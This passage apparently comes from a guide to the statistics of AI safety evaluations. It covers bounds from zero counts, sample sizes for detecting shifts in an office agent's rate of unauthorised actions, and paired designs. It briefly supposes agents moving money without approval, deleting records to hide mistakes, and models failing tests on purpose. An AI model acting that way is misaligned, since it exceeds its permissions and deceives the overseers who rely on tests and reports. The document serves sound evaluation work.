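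If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better from the positions it reaches in real use than from the prepared ones. The evaluation doesn't test this assumption.

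A more common worry is that the evaluators didn't find the best way to prompt the model. If the company had used only its first wording of the accounts task, all 300 attempts would probably have failed. It would have been right to say that this wording succeeds less than 1% of the time, but it would have badly underestimated what the agent can do with a better wording.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. To establish this bound, a developer has to specify the measure, build a test task that resembles the dangerous one, elicit the model's best performance on it and extrapolate to the real setting. The rule of three accounts only for random variation in the test results, not for a poor choice of task or weak elicitation.

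One way to check the elicitation is to run the same procedure on a model already known to have the capability, which Kaur calls a positive control. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-teaming campaign, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to shift the odds as much, if unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. If a tester tries 100 prompts in one campaign, adjusting each in light of the last, they count as one trial.

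Even good elicitation reflects only the methods available at the time. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large safety margin because later improvements in scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, may make the model more capable. UK AISI similarly says that arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous deserve less confidence as test results approach the danger threshold. All of these methods also assume that the model isn't failing on purpose, since deliberate failures in a test don't show the limits of what it can do elsewhere.

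### How developers report zero counts

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for zero or near-zero results that eight AI developers published between January 2025 and August 2026. For three developers, the selected result included a count, but the three counts were of different things. The last column of the table shows what the exact formula gives for each count, treating it as a random sample of independent trials.

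| Model | Reported result | What one trial is | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 | One run of a single task | 26% of runs |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | A reverse-engineering task, solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds | 53% of tasks |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | A hacking challenge, solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds | 21% of challenges |

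The bounds are high because the tests had few tasks or runs. The Claude result may represent 120 attempts, 30 on each of four tasks, which would give an upper bound of 2.5% on the success rate per attempt if all four tasks were equally hard. They probably weren't, and 30 failures on one task give an upper bound of 9.5% for that task.

The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft didn't include the number of trials. Microsoft's report on Phi-4-Mini listed a 0% defect rate for self-harm, which could mean no cases in 20 trials or 4 in 1,000, rounded down. For the eighth developer, Mistral, Singh found no suitable document among 50 news posts. The audit covered one claim per developer and favoured claims with counts, so it doesn't show how common each practice is. The missing numbers may appear elsewhere in the developers' publications.

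Kaur reached a similar view from nine technical reports and model cards. Only one result in them included exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials, and none included the correlation between trials. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic elicit their models' abilities poorly and usually don't explain why the results indicate safety.

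Even exact counts can leave the most useful rate unknown. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. According to Kaur, this gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so the rate per response is unknown.

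## How many trials does it take to detect a small shift?

The company still has to find out whether the line about deadlines made its office agent more likely to take unauthorised actions. If the rate rose from 10% to 12%, the company would need about 3,840 trials each with the old and new instructions to have a good chance of noticing. If it knew the old rate was exactly zero, 80 trials with the new instructions would be enough to notice a rise to 2%.

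### Deriving the number

The standard error of a measured rate depends on p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single yes-or-no grade when the true rate is p. The variance is 0.09 at a rate of 10% and 0.1056 at a rate of 12%.

Let p₁ be the baseline rate and p₂ the rate with the intervention. With n trials in each arm, the standard errors of the two arms combine, as before, to give the standard error of the measured shift:

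SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

If nothing has changed, chance produces a measured shift of more than 1.96 standard errors, up or down, in 5% of experiments. To hold false alarms to 5%, the company ignores any shift smaller than that. If there is a real shift, the measured shift falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of it in 20% of experiments. For an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power), the real shift must therefore be at least 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* calls this the "Rule of 2.8".

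Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In this formula, z_α/2 is 1.96 and controls false alarms, while z_β is 0.84 and controls misses. The square of their sum is about 7.85, so the office experiment needs 7.85 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,840 trials per arm. A rough estimate is 16 × p(1 − p) / (shift)², where p is the average of the two rates, which gives about 3,920.

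The formula is slightly simplified. If the instructions have no effect, both arms share the same rate, so the false-alarm part of the calculation should use the variance at that rate. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, complained that statisticians often overlooked this. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a version of the formula that allows for it. The correction matters little here, raising the number of trials from 3,838 to 3,841.

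A wrong guess about the size of the shift matters much more. If the new instructions raise the rate to 11.5% instead of 12%, an experiment with 3,840 trials per arm will detect the rise only about 56% of the time. In one of Columbia University's examples, the estimated requirement was 64 people per group, but modest uncertainty about the difference between the groups and the spread within them meant it could be anywhere from 30 to 160.

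The derivation also assumes that every trial is independent and uses a new prompt. Running both versions of the instructions on the same prompts, or running each prompt several times, requires a different standard error.

### Two curves and a threshold

Radar engineers faced a similar problem, because an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. *Detection theory*, which grew out of such work, is a useful way to picture the office experiment.

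If the company repeated the whole experiment thousands of times and plotted the measured shifts, they would form a bell curve. The curve would be centred on zero if the instructions had no effect and on 2 if they raised the rate by 2 points, with nearly the same shape in both cases. The company sees only one result and has to decide which curve it came from, so it sets a threshold. False alarms are results from the zero curve that lie beyond the threshold (or beyond the matching threshold for a fall), and misses are results from the other curve that don't reach it.

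The *sensitivity index*, written d′, is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard errors. With 1,000 trials per arm, the standard error is 1.40 points and d′ is 1.43, so the curves overlap heavily. The company could reach 80% power by lowering its threshold to a measured shift of about 0.8 points, but then more than half of harmless changes would cause false alarms. Running more trials makes the curves narrower without moving their centres. With 3,840 trials per arm, the standard error is 0.71 points, d′ is 2.8, and a threshold of 1.4 points keeps both error rates at the chosen levels.

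Those levels are a matter of judgement. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on whether it is worse to punish an innocent person or to free a guilty one. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

Reducing the risk of error by a given factor increases the number of trials by a smaller factor. For the shift from 10% to 12%, raising the power from 80% to 95% takes about 6,350 trials per arm. Cutting false alarms fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, while keeping the power at 80% takes about 8,350, which is 2.2 times the original number. Detecting a shift half as large, from 10% to 11%, takes nearly four times the original number. If the company tests ten versions of its instructions and applies Bonferroni's correction, it needs about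 6,510 trials per arm for the shift from 10% to 12%.

A company that cares only about increases can use a *one-sided* test, which needs fewer trials. This test puts the whole 5% risk of a false alarm on increases, which lowers 1.96 to 1.645 and the requirement to about 3,020 trials per arm. The company has to choose the test before seeing the results, and it can't use it to report a fall.

### The same shift from different baselines

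The table gives the number of trials needed in each arm for 80% power and 5% false alarms, rounded to three figures.

| Baseline rate | Rise of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,320 | 765 | 208 | 85 |
| 5% | 8,160 | 2,210 | 432 | 137 |
| 10% | 14,700 | 3,840 | 683 | 196 |
| 20% | 25,600 | 6,510 | 1,090 | 290 |
| 50% | 39,200 | 9,800 | 1,560 | 385 |

Detecting a 2-point rise takes almost 13 times as many trials from a baseline of 50% as from one of 1%, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, where the outcome of each trial is hardest to predict. The formula is the same for a behaviour and its absence, so detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes exactly as many trials as detecting a rise from 10% to 12%.

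MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 201 trials per group to distinguish a rate of 10% from 20%, and 389 to distinguish 50% from 60%. The formula gives similar figures, 196 and 385.

Solving the formula for the shift gives the smallest change an experiment of a given size can reliably detect, roughly 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n). *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer leak information they should keep private. With 117 cases per arm, it could reliably detect differences of at least 11.7 points, and with 50 cases per arm, at least 17.2 points. Those sizes were large enough for its main comparisons, where the differences were large. Some types of failure had as few as 18 cases, so the study reports those differences without testing them.

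Sample sizes in such calculations are easy to misread because they can count the runs in each arm or in both arms together. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional narratives affect models' approval decisions. With 20 runs per condition, the smallest shift it could detect was about 44 points. For all 14,618 runs together, the text gives a minimum of 2.2 points and a figure caption gives 1.6. The formula produces 2.2 if the two arms share the 14,618 runs and 1.6 if each arm has that many.

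Knowing the baseline saves far more than half the trials, because the company needs only one arm and the old rate no longer adds random variation. With a known old rate of exactly 10%, the company could detect a rise to 12% with about 1,860 trials in total, compared with 7,680 in a two-arm experiment. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a similar one-arm calculation for AI graders that sometimes change their verdicts. With a known 5% rate of random changes, detecting a 5-point increase takes 185 items and detecting a 3-point increase takes 477.

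Companies rarely know a baseline that well. The office agent's logs might contain a million jobs done under the old instructions, but if those jobs differ from the ones in the test, the logged rate is the wrong baseline.

A company might know the baseline rate exactly if it is zero. For example, if the old version of the agent had no access to the budget system, it could not have moved money without approval. A single unauthorised transfer by the new version then proves that the rate has risen, because the baseline has no random variation to allow for. If the new rate is 2%, the company has an 80% chance of seeing at least one transfer in 80 trials. The calculation is the same as for showing that a capability exists, with a transfer in place of a success.

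### When the counts are too small for a bell curve

The sample-size formula relies on the *central limit theorem*, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is good when each arm contains dozens of cases of the behaviour and dozens of trials without it. The office experiment should easily meet this condition, with about 384 cases in one arm and 461 in the other.

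The approximation fails when the baseline is zero. For one arm with a known baseline of 0% and a new rate of 2%, it gives 35 trials, but the chance of seeing at least one case in 35 trials is only 51%, not the intended 80%.

Small counts can also make a test too likely to find a change. Suppose a company sees no unauthorised actions in 100 trials with the old instructions and four in 100 with the new ones. The measured shift is 4 points and its estimated standard error is 1.96 points, so the shift is just large enough to count as significant. *Fisher's exact test* instead takes the total of four cases as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them this unevenly between the arms. All four would land in the same arm about once in eight experiments, too often to rule out luck.

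Exact tests usually need somewhat more data. A standard correction puts the requirement for Fisher's test at about 3,940 trials per arm to detect the rise from 10% to 12%, and about 865 to detect a rise from 1% to 3%. The correction adds roughly 100 trials per arm in each case, which is a negligible increase for the first experiment but about an eighth for the second.

The company needs far fewer trials if it knows that the baseline rate is zero. If it has to measure the old rate in a second arm and sees no cases there, the behaviour may still have been rare rather than absent. The other arm then needs at least six cases before Fisher's exact test rules out chance at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least six cases at a rate of 2%, the company needs about 394 trials in each arm, or 788 in all, compared with 80 when it knows the baseline is zero.

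Very large shifts are also a problem because they seem to need so few trials. *Characterization of the gut microbiome in Alzheimer disease and mild cognitive impairment*, a study of older people in Uganda, used the formula to plan for a difference between 70% and 20% and got 12 people per group, while MRC CBU's table lists 16.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated evaluations with known true scores and found that intervals based on the central limit theorem were unreliable when the evaluations were small. If a model gets every question wrong, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The paper recommends Wilson score intervals, which remain sensible at extreme scores, or Bayesian ones. It advises against using the theorem for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data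 points, but for rare behaviour the number of times the behaviour occurs is a better guide than the number of trials, so an experiment with 2,000 trials and three occurrences still needs an exact method.

### Why a cleverer test does not help

If the grades are yes-or-no and independent, the company cannot detect the shift with fewer trials than it would need by comparing two averages. Other methods, such as looking at the order of the results or training a classifier on the list of grades, would not reduce the number.

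The proof starts with the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, published in 1933. It applies when the data came from one of two fully specified sources, P or Q. One way to decide between them is to calculate the likelihood ratio of Q to P and choose Q if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The lemma is that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has more power.

For a single arm, the lemma's test amounts to counting unauthorised actions. Let P be a rate of 10% and Q a rate of 12%. Each unauthorised action multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.12/0.10, or 1.2, and each clean trial multiplies it by 0.88/0.90, or about 0.98. The order of the trials doesn't affect the product, so for a given number of trials, the ratio depends only on the number of unauthorised actions and rises with it. Setting a threshold for the ratio is therefore equivalent to setting one for the count.

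An experiment with two arms is more complicated because the company doesn't know either rate. Suppose it knew that either both versions of the instructions have a rate of 11%, or the old version has 10% and the new one 12%. The lemma gives the best test for this easier problem, and that test still needs about 3,840 trials per arm for a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power. The ordinary two-sided test, which doesn't require knowing the rates, has the same 2.5% chance of falsely reporting a rise and needs practically no extra trials.

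The lemma limits what anyone can learn from a given kind of data. A model's token probabilities provide more information about each response than a yes-or-no grade does, so a test that uses them can detect a shift with fewer queries.

### Where finding a behaviour becomes finding a change

The lemma identifies the best test but doesn't immediately show how the number of trials it needs depends on the baseline. To work that out, statisticians use measures of how much two sources of data differ.

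The simplest is *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of outcomes. According to the lecture notes *Learning and testing probability distributions*, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least one minus this distance. For a single trial of a behaviour that occurs at a rate of either 10% or 12%, the distance is 0.02, so the two error rates add up to at least 98%, compared with 100% for a tester who ignores the data and always reports "no change".

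Total variation is awkward to calculate for thousands of trials, so the next step uses the *squared Hellinger distance*. For yes-or-no data with rates p₁ and p₂, it is

H² = 1 − √(p₁p₂) − √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

The Hellinger distance H is zero when the rates are equal and one when a single trial is always enough to tell them apart. It is useful because 1 − H² multiplies across trials, becoming (1 − H²)ⁿ for n trials. The total variation distance for n trials is then at most √(1 − (1 − H²)²ⁿ).

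A test with 5% false alarms and 20% misses, which add up to 25%, needs a total variation distance of at least 75%. Putting 0.75 into the last expression and solving for n gives a minimum of about 0.41/H² trials. For rates of 10% and 12%, H² is about 0.00051, so every test needs at least about 800 trials, even when the baseline is known. The best one-sided test takes about 1,470, so the bound is within a factor of two of what is achievable. *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (Canonne, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) explains that, in general, the number of trials needed for a fixed level of reliability is within a constant factor of 1/H².

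The dependence on the baseline follows from H². Write δ for the shift, as a fraction.

- If δ is small compared with the baseline p, H² is about δ²/(8p(1 − p)), and the number of trials grows in proportion to p(1 − p)/δ².
- If the baseline is zero, H² is about δ/2, and the number of trials grows in proportion to 1/δ.

For a 2-point shift, H² is about 0.0005 at a baseline of 10% and 0.01 at a baseline of zero, so detecting the shift from zero takes roughly one-twentieth as many trials. Canonne and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with coins. Telling apart two coins whose chances of heads are close to 50% and differ by α takes on the order of 1/α² tosses, while telling a coin that never lands heads from one that lands heads with probability α takes on the order of 1/α. For a gap of 1 point, that is about 10,000 tosses against 100, ignoring constant factors.

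Finding out whether a behaviour exists is therefore the same problem as detecting a shift from a baseline of zero. Neyman and Pearson noted in a footnote that if the question is whether a bag contains a black ball, finding one in a sample settles it with certainty.

At a baseline of 10%, the company expects 10 unauthorised actions in 100 trials, give or take 3, even if nothing has changed. A 2-point rise adds only two more, which could easily be chance variation. In 10,000 trials, it expects 1,000, give or take 30, so the 200 extra actions from the same rise are far outside that range. If the baseline is zero, there is no chance variation, and a single unauthorised action is enough to show a change.

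There is no sharp boundary between the two situations. When both rates are below a few percent, 1 − p is close to one and the two-arm formula simplifies to

n ≈ 7.85 × (1/δ + 2p/δ²)

The first term is the number of trials needed to see enough cases at all, and the second is the number needed to tell them apart from the ones that would have happened anyway. The terms are equal when δ is twice p, where the behaviour has become three times as common. The first term is larger for shifts above that size, and the second is larger for shifts below it. From a baseline of 0.1%, halving the rise to be detected from 2 percentage points to 1 raises the requirement from about 420 trials per arm to 930, a little more than double. Halving it from 0.02 points to 0.01 raises the requirement from 431,000 to 1.65 million, nearly four times as many.

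When the baseline rate is zero, a test that reports a change only after seeing a case can't raise a false alarm, so more trials are needed only to make misses rarer. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, use this example to show that a formula based on H² alone can overstate the data needed when one kind of error has to be much rarer than the other. They derive a more general formula that accounts for both error rates, again up to constant factors.

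### Small shifts that are large changes

The rise from 10% to 12% is an *absolute* shift of 2 percentage points and a *relative* increase of 20%. The two measures rarely cause confusion when a behaviour is common, but they can give opposite impressions when it is rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it means the behaviour has become twice as common.

Detecting that doubling takes about 23,500 trials per arm. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000, because the shift is half as large. The next table shows how the number of trials needed to detect a given relative change rises as the behaviour becomes rarer.

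| Relative change | Trials per arm at a 10% baseline | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up by a fifth | 3,840 | 42,700 | 431,000 | 4.3 million |
| Doubling | 196 | 2,320 | 23,500 | 235,000 |
| Halving | 432 | 4,670 | 47,000 | 471,000 |

Each time the baseline rate falls tenfold, the number of trials needed rises about tenfold, so the number of cases stays roughly constant. To detect a halving, the baseline arm must contain about 47 cases of the behaviour, whether they come from 4,700 trials or 470,000. Columbia University rounds this up to a "Rule of 50", which it credits to the statistician Gerald van Belle. In its example, testing a drug that halves an 8% risk of heart attack takes 625 patients per group by the rule and 553 by the full calculation.

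Tests of harmful behaviour often use fewer trials than this. Kaur calculated the power of eight safety test suites to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate, which ranged from 14.9% for the smallest suite (250 prompts) to 59.3% for the largest (2,100 prompts). The calculation appears to use a one-sided test; with a two-sided test, the largest suite's power would be about 47%. Far fewer prompts are needed to put a limit on one model's harm rate. If none of 299 prompts produces a harmful response, that is enough to conclude that the rate is below 1%. Showing that a new version has halved a 1% rate takes 4,670 prompts for each version, about 31 times as many in total. A suite that is much too small to compare two models can therefore still support a claim about one. As Kaur points out, reporting only a suite's power to compare models understates what can be concluded when it finds no harmful responses.

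A minimum detectable shift quoted in percentage points can also mislead if it is applied to a behaviour with a different baseline rate. The office experiment, with 3,840 trials per arm, can detect a 2-point rise in unauthorised actions. Suppose the company uses the same trials to check for a more serious behaviour, such as deleting records to hide a mistake, which occurs in 0.1% of trials. It will reliably notice an increase only if the rate at least quadruples. If the rate doubles, the company should expect about four cases in one arm and eight in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

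Whether the absolute or the relative change matters more depends on the decision. Somebody counting the harm should care equally about a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 50% to 50.1%, because if a model handles ten million requests a day, each adds 10,000 incidents a day. But the second rise increases the total by only 0.2% and would take about 3.9 million trials per arm to detect.

Someone studying the intervention would be more interested in the doubling. If the new training doubles the chance of a behaviour wherever it occurs, the absolute increase will be much larger in situations where the behaviour is already common. A rate might rise from 5% to 10%, for example, which 432 trials per arm could detect. Testers can look for such situations and use importance sampling to convert the results into a rate for ordinary use. But an intervention that doubles a rate of 0.1% may have a different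 effect at 5%, so testers can't infer from a large shift in those situations alone how much the rare behaviour has changed elsewhere.

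## Is it better to add prompts or to sample each prompt more often?

The company needs 3,840 trials in each arm, all on different jobs. It may have only a few hundred jobs, since somebody has to write each one, fill its inbox and check that the grader scores it correctly. Running the same job several times is easier, but running one job ten times usually gives less information than running ten jobs once each.

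### Differences between prompts and randomness within them

Suppose the agent takes unauthorised actions in 10% of trials. Every job might carry a 10% risk, or one job in ten might always lead to an unauthorised action while the others never do. In the second case, running a job again gives the same result as the first run.

The *between-prompt variance*, σ_b², measures how much the elicitation probability p(x) differs from one prompt to another. The *within-prompt variance*, σ_w², is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), the randomness that remains when the prompt is fixed. Together they make up the variance of a single trial, which is 0.09 at a rate of 10%. If each of n prompts gets K trials, the standard error of the measured rate is

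SE = √((σ_b² + σ_w²/K) / n)

Extra trials on each prompt shrink only the second term, while extra prompts shrink both. The table shows the standard error from 1,000 trials at a rate of 10%.

| Source of the 10% rate | σ_b² | σ_w² | 1,000 jobs, one run each | 100 jobs, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every job has a 10% risk | 0 | 0.09 | 0.95 points | 0.95 points |
| Half the variance is between jobs | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.95 points | 2.2 points |
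| One job in ten always triggers it | 0.09 | 0 | 0.95 points | 3.0 points |

For a fixed number of trials, using more prompts is never worse and usually better. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives an example with 400 runs in which the variance between tasks (σ_b²) is five times the variance within tasks (σ_w²). Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would cut the standard error by a further 47%.

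The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between prompts, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). The same paper reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 for agents answering GAIA questions, which require web searches and other tools.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. In about 80% of cases, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. Running each problem an unlimited number of times would therefore narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%, and the interval for the most variable model's score by 23%. Treating the five runs as independent gives intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems.

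### Running both arms on the same prompts

When the company compares two versions of its instructions, it can use a *paired* design, which gives both versions the same jobs. It can then subtract one rate from the other job by job, which cancels out much of the difference between jobs. With separate sets of jobs, one version might happen to get more of the risky ones.

The formula in Miller's 2024 paper gives the number of prompts that a paired experiment needs:

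n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of prompts, each of which the company runs in both arms.
- δ is the shift to be detected, as a fraction.
- z_α/2 and z_β are again 1.96 and 0.84, for 5% false alarms and 80% power.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per prompt in arms A and B.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-prompt variances in the two arms.
- ω² is the variance of the true shift from one prompt to another. If p_A and p_B are a prompt's rates in the two arms, ω² = Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2Cov(p_A, p_B).

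The covariance term is the benefit of pairing, and it is large when the same prompts are risky in both arms. ω² is zero if the intervention changes every prompt's rate by the same amount. Pairing has no benefit if every prompt carries the same risk to begin with, because there are no differences between prompts to cancel.

Miller works through an example with ω² = 1/9 and no within-prompt variance, which is possible if testers read the model's answer probabilities instead of sampling answers. Detecting a 3-point difference between two models then takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 questions. In another example, with 198 questions and a within-prompt variance of 1/6 for each model, sampling each question 10 times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable shift from 13.2 points to 7.5.

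Both examples use 1/9 for ω² because of an arithmetic error; the correct value is 1/12. Miller assumes that each model's rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, and that the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5, which gives a covariance of 1/24. ω² is therefore 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. With this value, the first example needs 727 questions, and in the second, sampling each question more often lowers the minimum detectable shift from 12.9 points to 6.8.

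Sampling each question more often soon stops helping because it doesn't reduce ω². In the corrected example, 100 samples per question would lower the minimum detectable shift to 5.9 points, and no number of samples per question would lower it below 5.7. Asking 1,980 questions once each would lower it to 4.1 points, with the same number of trials as asking 198 questions ten times each.

### How much pairing saves in practice

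Miller's variances were illustrative, but later work has measured real ones. If the two arms have similar variances and each runs every prompt once, pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by a fraction equal to the correlation between the arms' scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks, so pairing would reduce the number of prompts needed by 30% to 70%.

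*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the variances for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the randomness in the models' answers to the same question was usually larger than the variation across questions in the true difference between the models. Averaging several answers to each question therefore helps much more in a paired comparison than for a single model's score.

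Wang illustrates this with models that solve about half of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval. The table shows how large a measured difference must be to be significant.

| | One answer per problem | Many answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Separate problems | 11 points | 8 points |
| Same problems | 8 points | 2–4 points |

These are thresholds for significance. To find a real difference with 80% power, it would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

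This result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that repetition barely improves a single score. Most of the uncertainty in a single score comes from some problems being harder than others. Pairing removes much of that uncertainty and leaves mostly randomness within problems, which repetition can reduce. This randomness was especially dominant when Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. The standard error from differences between problems was only about a sixth of the standard error from randomness within them, so averaging 36 answers to each problem would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer size.

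The two versions of an agent before and after a change to its instructions are also closely related, so averaging may help just as much when comparing them. But all of Wang's data came from tests of whether answers were correct, so the same pattern may not hold for unauthorised actions.

### When the company runs out of jobs

Suppose that, in both arms, differences between jobs account for half the variance of a single office trial, and that a job's rates under the old and new instructions have a correlation of 0.9. Then σ_A² + σ_B² is 0.098 and ω² is about 0.010. Miller's formula gives these requirements for detecting the rise from 10% to 12%.

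| Runs of each job in each arm | Jobs needed | Trials per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,117 | 2,117 |
| 2 | 1,157 | 2,314 |
| 5 | 582 | 2,910 |
| 10 | 390 | 3,900 |
| 50 | 236 | 11,800 |
| Unlimited | 198 | Unlimited |

Pairing alone reduces the number of trials needed per arm from about 3,840 to 2,117. Running each job ten times reduces the number of jobs needed to 390 but almost doubles the number of trials. A company with only 150 jobs can't reach 80% power, no matter how many times it runs each one.

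That limit applies if the company wants to know about office jobs in general. If the agent will only ever do those 150 jobs, how the shift might differ on other jobs doesn't matter, so ω² drops out of the formula and about 13 runs of each job in each arm would be enough. *New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population they represent *generalized accuracy*. It recommends that evaluators state which one they are estimating.

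Bjarnason and colleagues found that about ten runs of a coding benchmark can detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs can detect a 1-point improvement. Both figures apply only to the benchmark's own 500 tasks. A claim that the better agent would also do better on new tasks needs a wider margin of error.

### The cheapest number of runs

Most companies could write more jobs if they were willing to pay. Let c be the cost of a new job and s the cost of one trial. With K runs of each job in each arm, the experiment costs n(c + 2Ks). Write S for σ_A² + σ_B², so that the variance of the measured shift is (ω² + S/K)/n. Multiplying the cost by the variance removes n and gives

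ω²c + 2Ss + 2Kω²s + Sc/K

The best K makes this product as small as possible, since that gives the lowest cost for any chosen precision. The first two terms don't depend on K. The third rises with K and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

K = √(Sc / (2ω²s))

In the office example, S/(2ω²) is about 4.9. If a new job costs 20 times as much as a trial, the best K is √(4.9 × 20), or about 10. The experiment then costs as much as 15,600 trials, compared with about 46,600 if each job is run only once in each arm. The exact choice of K matters little, because 5 runs would cost only 12% more than 10, and 20 runs only 13% more. If a new job costs the same as a trial, the best K is 2, and if new jobs are free, it is 1.

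For the rate in a single arm, the same reasoning gives the formula that Zhou and colleagues derive, K = √(σ_w²c / (σ_b²s)). On their programming problems, σ_w² was only about 0.28 times σ_b², so five runs per problem would be the best choice only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. They say that repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, but that threshold allows K to be a fraction. With whole numbers of runs, two per problem are better than one only when a problem costs more than about seven runs.

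To use these formulas, the company has to estimate the variances from a small pilot with at least two runs of each job in each arm. The averages for individual jobs vary partly because of randomness within jobs, so their variance overstates the differences between jobs. Subtracting σ_w²/K from that variance gives an estimate of σ_b² for each arm, and subtracting (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K from the variance of the measured shifts gives an estimate of ω². When Wang left out this correction in a test with five answers per question, the estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half their problems were enough to estimate the intraclass correlation to within about 0.1 on average.

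Rewording each prompt can be more useful than repeating it exactly. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. One plan, based on a pilot, added new questions until it had used all 200, then added new wordings of the same questions. Asking each question three times in the same words gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. At the larger budgets, the plan's error was about half that of asking every question once in a single wording. The office company could also reword its job descriptions between runs, as long as both arms get the same rewordings and the jobs stay the same.

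### Why a lower temperature is no remedy

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness within prompts, because the variance may move from within prompts to between them, where sampling each prompt more often can't reduce it.

If a model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, the between-prompt variance is 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half the questions and wrong on the rest. This reduces the within-prompt variance to zero but triples the between-prompt variance to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, but with many answers per question, the higher temperature gives a much more precise score.

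Wang saw the same pattern in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the variance in paired comparisons came from randomness in repeated answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most of it came from differences between questions. The total variance was similar at both temperatures.

A lower temperature can also change the rate being measured. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between one third and 1, the average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero. The distortion can be much larger for uncommon behaviour. Suppose an unauthorised transfer depends on a single token, which the agent picks with a probability of 10% under the old instructions and 12% under the new ones. At temperature zero, it never picks that token under either version, so the test can't detect the difference.

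Setting the temperature to zero may not reduce the variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested six combinations of model and supporting software, and in all six, scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual setting.

### Prompts that resemble one another

Different prompts may also not be independent evidence. A reading test might ask 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong.

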